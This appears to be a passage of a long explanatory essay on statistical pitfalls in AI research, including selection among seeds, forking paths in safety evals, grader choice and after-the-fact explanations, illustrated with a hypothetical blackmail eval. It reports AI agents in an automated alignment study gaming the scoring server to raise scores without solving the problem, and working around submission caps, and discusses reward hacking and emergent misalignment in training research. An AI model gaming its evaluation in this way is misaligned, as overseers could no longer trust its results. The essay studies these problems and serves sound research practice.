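Some of these false discoveries were too small to matter. The accuracy of models fine-tuned without privacy had a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, so a statistically significant improvement could be trivial. When Bao and Bindschaedler trained models from scratch on the same images, the accuracy gap between the best and worst of 500 seeds was 3.6 points without privacy and up to 5.6 with it, large enough to be mistaken for a real advance.

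The simulation shows the effect selection could have, not how often researchers do it, and Bao and Bindschaedler don't accuse anyone of it. They also tried to reproduce 11 published techniques. Their results were consistent with the original papers for all 11, but only seven techniques fully delivered their improvements on other datasets or model designs. The weaknesses they found in the other four included narrow sets of tests and results from a single run.

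### Agents with unlimited attempts

AI agents can try far more variants than the 20 a human team might try in a month, and in April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which they did. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This is a stand-in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

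The measure of success was performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{strong model's score if trained on correct answers}-\text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% when trained on correct answers, a strong model that reaches 65% when trained on the teacher's answers has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.25. In this invented example, each percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, so a little noise in accuracy can look like progress.

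The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong model four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different starting direction and a shared forum for findings, reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

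The agents never saw the correct answers for the test set. They sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score, and they could do this as often as they liked. Each score told them which version to keep, so the test set was helping to choose between versions even though it played no part in training. That is the job of a validation set, and Wen and colleagues say as much: "essentially our test set is a validation set". (Statisticians have formal guarantees for some kinds of repeated testing, but unlimited direct scoring is not one of them.)

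In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their seed, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. This can be worse than ordinary selection because a model that happens to do well on those particular test questions can pass some of that advantage on to its successors, so luck can build up over generations. Another of the agents' methods used seeds legitimately by training 16 models with different seeds and combining their predictions, which gave a PGR of 0.93.

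The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the authors had predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

Noise alone probably cannot explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. If equally good methods had PGR scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, again an invented figure, the best of 1,000 submissions would score about 0.32 above their average. Tests on data the agents had not used to develop their methods provide better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where its score was about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance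 worse on coding. So at least one method's success was due to much more than luck, though 0.97 is not a fair estimate of how it would score on a new task.

### The transfer that failed

Wen and colleagues tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. Since it was the best of those they tried, 0.5 is probably an overestimate.

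The two accounts of the study differ on which method failed at production scale. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method. The more specific technical account identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, not the one that reached 0.97. If that is right, nobody has tested the 0.97 method at production scale, and the failure neither confirms nor refutes it.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the problem was "an elicitation failure on our part", meaning they failed to draw out what the strong model already knew. The method uses the strong model's own judgment of which response is better to correct mistakes in the weak teacher's answers. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B. They suggest that letting it reason before answering, or scoring the responses in a richer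 way, might have produced a clearer signal.

This explanation is plausible because it fits how the method works. Something similar also seems to have happened on the coding task, where the method that failed relied on the strong model's untrained judgment, which was poor. But the researchers offered the explanation after seeing the result and had not tested it. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they started with. That would explain the failure too, but it's less hopeful, because asking Sonnet 4 better questions would not necessarily fix the problem.

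To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers could ask Sonnet 4 for its preferences in the richer ways they describe, check that the signal is stronger, and train several seeds with and without the method. If the signal improves but the gain stays within the noise, elicitation was not the main problem. They could also return to the small models, deliberately weaken the signal, and see whether the method stops working. Until then, the failed transfer is only modest evidence against the method's generality, because it comes from one idea and one trial.

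### Remedies and their price

The easiest remedy is to reduce the noise that can make a lucky run look best. In Wang's example, a model gets half the questions right on a coding eval with 164 questions. With separate samples and one answer per question, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the questions or averaging over many answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The blackmail team already has paired scenarios, so it could run each one ten times instead of once without any extra training. Wang's data come only from evals with right and wrong answers, so the reduction in noise could be different for honeypots.

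The team can easily report how many variants it tried. A reader who knows that the 10% was the best of 20 can then look up the factor of 1.87 and see that luck could account for the drop. The team could also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 variants and a standard error of 2.5 points, the winner would then have to score about 7.4% or lower, before any allowance for seeds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's follow-up to the weak-to-strong study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes its best of roughly 150 methods as "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations".

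The count of runs has to include failed and abandoned ones, so an automatic log is better than memory. Limiting the number of attempts is harder than counting them. Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions suppressed their agents' exploits only when it was as tight as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared.

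Repeating training with different seeds is the remedy that tests the training method itself, but it takes more compute than the others. Bao and Bindschaedler used three runs per experiment in most of their replications because private training is slow. By their rule, three runs are enough only for improvements of about 2.3 standard deviations or more.

A team with a fixed number of training runs can try many mixes once or fewer mixes several times. Suppose the blackmail team has 24 runs, and seeds and measurement noise vary as before. If it tries 24 useless mixes once each, the best will lead by about 8.5 points through luck. If it tries six useless mixes with four seeds each and compares the averages, the best will lead by about 2.8. But it will then leave 18 other mixes untried, one of which might have worked. As a compromise, the team can try many mixes once, use the scores to pick the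 most promising one, and use the remaining runs to test that mix and the original on new seeds. It should leave the winning run out of the final average, since that run won partly through luck.

When a single run costs millions of dollars, the team may not be able to afford even that. It can repeat the runs with different seeds on a smaller model, but the results may not carry over to the full-sized one, as the Sonnet 4 trial suggests. If it can afford only one full-sized run of each mix, it can still record accurately in its log that one model trained with honesty documents blackmailed in 10% of scenarios, that this was the lowest rate among 20 mixes, and that nobody has repeated the run with another seed.

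## Choices made after seeing the results

A team that trains a single new model can still report a lucky result, because it can score that model in more than one way. Suppose the honesty mix was the only one the blackmail team tried. Of the 200 transcripts, a few break off mid-sentence, two graders disagree about a dozen, and in several the model mentions the affair to the engineer without demanding anything. The team has to decide how to count these transcripts. If it decides after seeing the blackmail rate, it may be choosing among results, much as it would if it trained several models and chose which one to report.

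### Four ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated how much this freedom matters. They simulated psychology experiments that started with 20 people per group, using random data so that there was no effect to find. They then counted how often a researcher with some freedom would still get a result significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
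|---|---|
| (a) Report either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| (b) Add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant, then test again | 7.7% |
| (c) Adjust for gender or not, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| (d) Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Both (a) and (b) | 14.4% |
| (a), (b) and (c) | 30.9% |
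| All four | 60.7% |

Four separate chances of error at these rates would add up to only about 36%. The real total is higher because the researcher can combine the choices, trying each outcome measure with each adjustment in each pair of conditions.

Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in a real experiment to get an impossible result. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard an instrumental piece (*p* = 0.040). The researchers had left out the students who heard a third song, collected a dozen measures, checked for significance after about every ten students, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, *p* was 0.33.

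In another simulation, a researcher started with 10 observations per group and tested again each time one more was added to each group, up to 50. The researcher found a false effect 22% of the time. Repeated checking is easy in a tuning loop, where a team can always write more scenarios.

Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers report every measure and condition, how they decided when to stop collecting data, and what the result would be without any exclusions or adjustments. They rejected a Bonferroni correction because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding. They also asked for at least 20 observations per group, but not everyone understood why. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) begin their look back at the paper by quoting a 2012 article that cited it as a reason for "purposefully avoiding an unnecessarily large sample". A large sample does not raise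 the false-positive rate if the researchers fix its size beforehand.

### Why running one analysis is not enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can let the data shape their analysis even if they run only one. Let *y* be the data, *φ* the analysis choices and *T* the test. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes *T*(*y*; *φ*). One who tries many analyses and reports the best computes *T*(*y*; *φ*<sub>best</sub>(*y*)), which people call fishing or p-hacking. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), a single test whose details depend on the data, so different data would have led them to a different test.

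A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, calculated over all the data the study could have produced. If different data would have led the researchers to run different tests, the false positives from those tests count too. Suppose that 100 of the blackmail team's 200 scenarios give the model minutes to act and the other 100 give it several days. The team plots the results and then runs one test, on the urgent half, the slow half or all 200 scenarios, depending on which shows the clearest effect. If the documents have no effect and the two halves vary independently, that test will be significant about 11.5% of the time, not 5%. The team could also explain either pattern well. If blackmail changed only in the urgent half, the team could say that honesty has become a reflex, and if it changed only in the slow half, that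 the model needs time to reflect.

Gelman and Loken's examples come from psychology. One study reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The researchers told critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. A pattern in pink alone would also have fitted the theory. The study compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Either choice would have seemed natural to researchers who saw only their own data.

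Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who use a *p*-value can fairly be criticised for analyses they never ran, because using a *p*-value already involves a claim about data that never occurred. They have more sympathy for researchers who admit that other data would have led to another paper and say they are only reporting what they found. But those researchers can no longer rely on the *p*-value and have to consider how plausible the effect was beforehand. In a well-known study of extrasensory perception, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance (*p* = 0.01). If every true success rate were equally likely beforehand, this result would make it over 99% probable that the students' true rate was above chance. That assumption is unreasonable because earlier attempts to demonstrate precognition had failed.

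Forking paths matter most when effects are small and measurements are noisy. A fall in the blackmail rate from 96% to zero would appear with any sensible grader, but a fall from 15% to 10% might appear with only some of them.

Reasonable choices about analysis can change a result. *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios, for which 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables. Because all the teams had the same data, none of this spread comes from sampling, and no team's standard error would have reflected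 it.

### The forks in a safety eval

The blackmail team has at least as many choices as the football analysts. A modest list might look like this:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Four versions of the instructions to the email agent | 4 |
| Answer format | The model writes emails, or picks from a list of actions | 2 |
| Grader | Two language models, or a keyword search | 3 |
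| Exclusions | None, garbled outputs, or outputs that mention a test | 3 |
| Threshold | Count only explicit threats, or hints as well | 2 |
| Model reported | The last saved version, the best one, or an average of several | 3 |

These choices combine to give 432 possible analyses. The team can make the last four choices after collecting the transcripts, which gives it 54 possible results for each prompt and format. Most of the 432 analyses would agree closely, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. But even if they amounted to only 14, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 51%.

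Writing a rule down in advance does not always remove the fork. Rubin (2017), in *The garden of forking paths*, gives the example of a researcher who drops a questionnaire item if it makes the scale less consistent in the current sample. The rule is fixed, but whether the item is dropped depends on the sample. Dropping items can decide a result. Gelman and Loken quote a study of men's arm size and political attitudes in which an effect became significant in the American sample only after the researchers removed two unreliable items. The blackmail team would create a similar fork if it dropped any scenario on which its graders often disagreed.

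Published work on language models leaves many such choices open. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security for nine common pitfalls, including sensitivity to prompt wording, inaccurate labels written by models, and model names that can refer to several versions. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of those present. A pitfall doesn't necessarily make a paper's results wrong, and some are hard to avoid. But a reader who doesn't know which version of a model the researchers tested can't tell whether another version would have given a different answer.

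### A safety study that listed its forks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the choices made in one safety study. Gringras tested whether models remain as safe inside a scaffold, which is software that calls a model several times and combines or revises its answers. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered 2,617 items directly and through three scaffolds. The items came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, refusals (including needless ones) and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

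Before collecting the data, Gringras listed 29 choices open to the analyst, six of them about scoring. With only two options for each, there would be 2²⁹ (about 537 million) possible analyses.

Two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, has a separate call answer each part, and combines the answers. The largest losses were on multiple-choice benchmarks, where the calls that answered the parts almost never saw the options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 items for five models, four recovered 40% to 91% of their losses and Llama 4 recovered nothing. So part of the apparent loss of safety probably came from a change in the question.

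This led to a separate experiment in which five models answered the same 220 items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge that Gringras included for comparison, they were 9.2 points lower. These gaps combine the effects of two choices, format and scoring method, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones. The format also changed which model ranked first on 70 sycophancy items. GPT-5.2 led the multiple-choice version with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but Opus led the open-ended version with 75.0% against 60.0%. Either developer could choose a format after seeing the scores and truthfully report that its model scored highest.

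The choice of grader mattered as much. Gringras had registered a language model as the grader for refusals, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two graders agreed poorly on 11,622 answers, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, a 14.2-point fall in one measure of DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline questions became a 3.6-point rise with the registered grader. The apparent rate of scaffolds leaking information in intermediate steps fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. The fifth finding, a fall in needless refusals, stayed about the same.

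Registering the plan did not prevent a more basic mistake. The 500 items that Gringras registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be questions about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention (a standard component of language models). After some data were in, Gringras added 500 opinion questions that do test sycophancy, recorded the change in an addendum, and kept the original items as a control to show whether scaffolds disrupt answers that have nothing to do with safety. One confirmed prediction depends on the new items, on which a scaffold where a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer reduced sycophancy by 2.1 points. The change is defensible because the reason for it lies in the wording of the questions, which anyone can check, and not in the scores.

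### When the grader is a language model

A team that replaces a keyword search with a language model still has to choose a model and a prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices change a conclusion. They had 18 models label texts under various prompts for 37 social science tasks, such as classifying the ideology of a party manifesto. They then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one reached using human labels.

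Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. Most errors were missed effects rather than invented ones. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could choose among the models and a few paraphrased prompts to produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. For 68.3% of the real effects, some combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

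Baumann and colleagues distinguish this from p-hacking because the choices affect the data before any analysis begins. The two problems add to each other. A team could choose its statistical method in advance and still get the result it wanted by rewording the grader's instructions.

The 31% is not an estimate for safety evals. It includes cases where an effect just reaches significance with human labels and just misses it with a model's labels, and error rates approached 70% for results near the threshold. Blackmail may also be easier to recognise than political ideology. But the blackmail team's result is near the threshold too, so the warning applies more to that team than to one with a large effect.

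Careful prompting helped little, since differences between prompts accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. Human labels helped more. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but could raise the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. The blackmail team has only 400 transcripts from the two models, so people could read them all, preferably without knowing which model wrote which. At five minutes each, this would take about 33 hours.

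### Running all the reasonable analyses

When several choices are defensible, a team can run a multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis under every combination of those choices and shows all the results. In later work, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed the specification curve, a way to display and test such a set of results.

The blackmail team would first list its choices and the reasonable options for each, then remove combinations that make no sense. It would compute the difference in blackmail between the old and new models for each remaining combination, or for a random sample if there were too many. It would then plot the differences from the largest fall to the largest rise. A panel underneath would show which options produced each point, so a reader could see, for instance, whether all the large falls came from the same grader.

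The team cannot simply count the significant results and treat them as separate confirmations, because they all come from the same transcripts. Instead, it can test the curve as a whole. For each scenario, it randomly swaps or keeps the labels "old model" and "new model", then recomputes all 432 differences. It repeats this perhaps 500 times. If only 2% of the shuffled curves contain as many significant falls as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. (This does not cover differences between training seeds, since the team still has only one model of each kind.)

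Gringras ran two sets of analyses. The main curve had 18 analyses, which combined three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. An exploratory curve varied nine choices across 384 analyses. Of these, 256 included map-reduce, which significantly lowered safety in 233 (91%). The harm is therefore robust to these choices, though the curves cover only part of the list of 29 and include fewer analyses than the 1,000 to 2,000 Gringras had planned.

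The scaffold with the critic slightly but significantly lowered safety in the main analysis, yet 74.2% of the analyses in the exploratory curve found that it significantly improved safety. A reader who saw only one of these results would think the question is more settled than it is.

Critics object that this method gives a poor analysis the same weight as a good one. Suppose the blackmail team's keyword search is useless, and blackmail falls in every analysis that uses either of the other two graders but in none that uses the keyword search. Then 288 of the 432 analyses, or 67%, show a fall, and the evidence looks mixed when it should not. Choosing which analyses go into the curve is also a fork, because the team could raise that share to 80% by adding two more language models that grade in almost the same way as the first two, with hardly any new evidence.

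One reply is that the list should contain only options an informed critic would accept. The team could have people label some transcripts and drop any grader that often disagreed with the labels, as long as it did this before looking at how each grader affected the result. Another reply is that readers should look at the panel as well as the percentage. If every analysis without a fall uses the keyword search, the disagreement comes from that grader, and the team can check it.

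Weighting analyses by quality helps only if people can judge quality. In the red-card study, Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither peer ratings of the analyses nor the analysts' expertise or prior beliefs explained the variation in results, so giving more weight to the highly rated analyses would probably not have settled the question. Safety teams can judge quality more easily, at least for graders, because they can compare a grader with careful human readers, whereas nobody knows the correct answer about referees' bias.

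An error shared by every analysis is harder to deal with, because the specification curve does not show it. Gringras compared commercial agent frameworks and found a gap of 48 points between two of them on the factual questions. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter, so when a model began with "I can determine that...", it recorded the answer as "I". Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. In the same comparison, no model ever chose "unknown" on the bias benchmark, which looked like a dramatic increase in bias until Gringras noticed that the prompts had left out the answer options. The scoring error had not been visible in the specification curve, and Gringras found both problems by reading the raw prompts and answers. Both false results had come with a plausible explanation of how the frameworks might have caused them.

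## Explanations written after the result is known

After the blackmail rate fell to 10%, the team explained in its write-up, "Blackmail depends on concealment, so we expected documents about honesty to reduce it." This is a reasonable argument, but the team had already tried three other mixes of documents. If one with documents about courage had produced the lowest rate, the team would probably have explained that result by saying that blackmail is cowardly.

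Kerr (1998) named this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and defined it as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. The team's paragraph is an example because it contains the words "we expected". Without them, it would be an ordinary post-hoc rationale, formed after the team saw the result and not tested separately. Kerr listed twelve possible harms of HARKing, the first of which is that it turns false positives into theories that are hard to eradicate.

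*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes machine learning's version of after-the-fact explanation, "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. Students modify an existing model by trial and error, keep going in whichever direction helps, and stop when they have a publishable result, at which point "an explanation is forged". The paper is an insiders' account and does not measure how often this happens.

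AI agents can now do the trial and error and also write the explanation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents completed the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. According to R&D World, one reviewer wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", though this is one person's opinion of one of the two cases. A model can write a fluent explanation of almost any result in seconds. If it can explain a lucky result about as easily as a real effect, a plausible explanation is no evidence that the effect is real.

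### A defence of late hypotheses

Rubin (2022) argues in *The Costs of HARKing* that the timing of a hypothesis matters less than Kerr thought. A hypothesis draws support from the theory and evidence that existed before the study and from its fit with the new result. The mistake is to count the result twice, first as the reason to find the hypothesis plausible and then as confirmation of it.

In Rubin's example, students who eat an apple every day for a week end up in a better mood than a control group. The researcher did not expect this, but searches the literature and finds a theory that vitamin C improves mood and evidence that apples contain a lot of it. A reader can use the theory and evidence to judge how plausible it is that eating apples improves mood, without looking at the new result, and then update that judgment using the result. Rubin holds that this works even if the paper misleads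 the reader about whether the hypothesis or the result came first.

Kerr had considered a similar argument and doubted that anyone who knows a result can reconstruct an unbiased estimate of how plausible it was beforehand. Rubin replies that readers don't have to rely on the researcher's private feelings, because they can check the published reasoning. Another objection is that existing theory is rich enough to explain anything. Rubin accepts that researchers can derive hypotheses to fit any set of results, but says that scientists look for the best explanation, and readers can recognise a poor one.

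This defence is stronger for apples than for language models. Chemists can measure vitamin C, and the theory would have been no help if apples had contained none. The blackmail team has no comparable theory of how documents change a model's behaviour. Its background knowledge could support honesty or courage equally well, so the reasoning in its write-up adds little to the hypothesis's plausibility. Readers can check whether the same reasoning, with a few words changed, would have predicted the opposite result.

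Rubin also separates HARKing from hiding the number of tests. Bell and Kampman (2021) say in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that every form of HARKing invalidates statistical hypothesis testing. Rubin holds that a test can still be valid when a researcher hides when the hypothesis arose, as long as they disclose every test of it and adjust for the number of tests. Rubin seems right that hiding the number of tests does the most damage. It is more important for readers to know that the team tried several mixes than to know when somebody first thought of concealment.

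That is no reason to hide the timing, though. In *Harking, Sharking, and Tharking*, Hollenbeck and Wright (2017) say that secret HARKing in a paper's introduction is never justified, but they think transparent HARKing in its discussion section can help science. The team could be transparent by replacing "we expected" with "after seeing the result, we suspect", which would also make clear that the explanation still needs a test.

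### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating one its author already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes should impress only the uninformed. John Maynard Keynes later sided with Mill, arguing that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis stronger.

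Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to argue for the value of prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, also with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so it is far more likely that the second person has some reliable method, however odd that would be.

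Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The person who only watched them then seems about as trustworthy as the person who predicted them, since anyone can see the pattern. The order of events is the same as in Maher's version, so order alone cannot explain why the predictor seems more trustworthy there.

The philosopher John Worrall argues that how well a fact supports a theory depends on whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory. Astronomers knew about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, yet it strongly supports the theory because Einstein didn't have to adjust anything to account for it. By contrast, the naturalist Philip Gosse explained fossils by proposing that God had created the rocks with fossils already in them. The idea of creation doesn't determine which fossils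 should be in which rocks, so Gosse had to take every detail from the rocks. For Worrall, the fossils support Gosse's version only for someone who already accepts creation, and they give creation itself no support.

The blackmail team's explanation is closer to Gosse's. Its general idea is that models absorb values from documents, which doesn't specify which value reduces blackmail. The team chose honesty based on its scores. If the general idea is true, the scores may be a reason to prefer honesty to courage, but they do little to support that idea, because one of the mixes was bound to score best.

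A theory adjusted to fit data can still be sound. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier proposed an unseen planet to account for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They also worked out where to look, and observers found Neptune. Deborah Mayo gives a simpler example, in which someone averages a class's exam scores and reports the result as the class average. That claim comes entirely from the data and is certain to be right, barring arithmetic errors. Likewise, the team can safely derive "this model blackmailed in 10% of the scenarios" from its data, but its claim about the cause went beyond that data.

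Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, say what can go wrong. Data contain noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise as well as the signal. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the researcher does not guard against this overfitting. Their account builds on a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that estimates how well a model *M* will predict new data:

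$$\log \Pr(\text{data}\mid L(M))-k$$

Here *L*(*M*) is the version of the model that fits the data best, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. In large samples, a useless parameter still improves the fit by about half a unit of log probability on average, by fitting noise. Subtracting one unit per parameter usually more than cancels this gain, although a useless parameter will still raise the score about 16% of the time. Verbal explanations have adjustable parts too. "Honesty reduces blackmail, except in urgent scenarios" has one more than "honesty reduces blackmail", namely the exception.

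As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before proposing hers. If we can inspect both theories and calculate their scores, how each was built makes no difference. Otherwise, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence for Annie.

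The timing of an explanation is usually a sign of how much freedom the researcher had. A reader who knows exactly what an explanation claims and which alternatives the team tried can assess it without knowing the date. Readers of a safety paper rarely know that much, so a dated prediction is valuable to them. The date is still an imperfect sign, because a vague prediction leaves plenty of freedom, and a team that has publicly predicted a fall in blackmail has a motive to prefer the grader that shows one.

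Timing itself matters when the team claims to understand its model well enough to predict what the next change to the data will do. Explaining old results cannot establish this, however good the explanations are. The team has to make correct predictions before seeing the results. Someone who can always tell whether blackmail will rise or fall is 32 times as likely to make five correct predictions in a row as someone who is guessing.

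### Batch normalization

Even a method that works as intended can have the wrong explanation. In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced a technique that soon became standard in image recognition. During training, a neural network processes examples in small batches. Batch normalization takes each internal signal *x*, subtracts its mean over the batch, *μ*, and divides by its standard deviation, *σ*:

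$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero, and the network then learns how far to rescale and shift the result. With this technique, one image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each layer of a network learns from the output of earlier layers, and that this output keeps changing during training. They called this change "internal covariate shift" and said that batch normalization helped by reducing it.

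Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained one network without batch normalization, one with it, and a third with it plus random noise added after every normalized layer. They changed the noise's mean and spread at each training step to bring back the moving target. The third network's internal signals were less stable than the first's, but it trained almost as well as the second and much better than the first.

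The benefit was real, then, but it did not depend on stable signals. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the training problem smoother, so that the gradient at each step is a better guide to the next. They also proposed this explanation after the benefit was known, but they supported it with measurements and with theorems about adding a single normalized layer.

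Ioffe and Szegedy present internal covariate shift as the problem they set out to solve with batch normalization, so their explanation was not obviously HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). If they did start from that problem, the faster training was a successful prediction. But it did not confirm their explanation, because a smoother training problem would have produced the same speed-up.

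The mistake did engineers little harm, since they could measure accuracy directly and keep using the technique. Safety teams depend more on their explanations. The blackmail team cannot measure what its model will do in untested situations, so it might reason that a model that now values honesty will also refrain from fraud. That inference has no basis if the documents only made the model's prose calmer.

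### Inoculation prompting and a fact about Venus

Tan et al. and Wichers et al. introduced inoculation prompting in 2025 as a way to train a model on flawed data without teaching it the flaws. Suppose the training answers are all in French and all playful, and a developer wants the model to learn only the French. The developer adds the instruction "Give a playful response to the following message" to every training example and leaves it out when using the finished model. According to the rationale, the instruction already makes the model playful, so training teaches it little about playfulness but still teaches it to answer in French.

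A less flattering explanation is that the model may learn to show its new habits only when it sees a particular line, because every training example contains that line and the test does not. If so, both playfulness and the use of French should fall at test time, and an irrelevant line should work as well as the instruction.

Researchers checked this in seven setups from the two original papers. In some runs they replaced the instruction with an irrelevant statement, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" or one saying that the model is a perfume designer in New York. If only the meaning of the instruction matters, these statements should have no effect. The table gives the researchers' own ratings of the evidence.

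| What the training data teach | Evidence that irrelevant prompts suppress a trait | Evidence that inoculation also suppresses the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and all capitals | None: the traits generalised better | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong |
| Reward hacking (gaming the stated scoring rule) | Moderate | Strong |
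| Python exercises | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasion, with toxic language | Moderate | Moderate |

In the medical, coding and reward-hacking setups, the "wanted" trait is the narrow habit in the training data, and the unwanted one is emergent misalignment, the wider bad behaviour that such training can cause. In models trained on insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and so did training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another. A researcher who had changed the prompt for some other reason could easily have credited the improvement to that reason.

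The researchers also reworded the inoculation prompt thousands of times so that the model could not tie its habits to one fixed sentence. In the French and playful case, this restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly, as the original rationale would predict. In most other cases the unwanted trait also returned, and with insecure code the reduction in misalignment disappeared. These results are hard to interpret because rewording may also weaken genuine inoculation.

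A different problem arose with some of the inoculation prompts, which asked directly for the behaviour in the training data, such as harmful medical advice. A model that follows such a prompt already gives the training answers, so training barely changes it. The model may therefore have learned very little, even though the result looks like selective learning.

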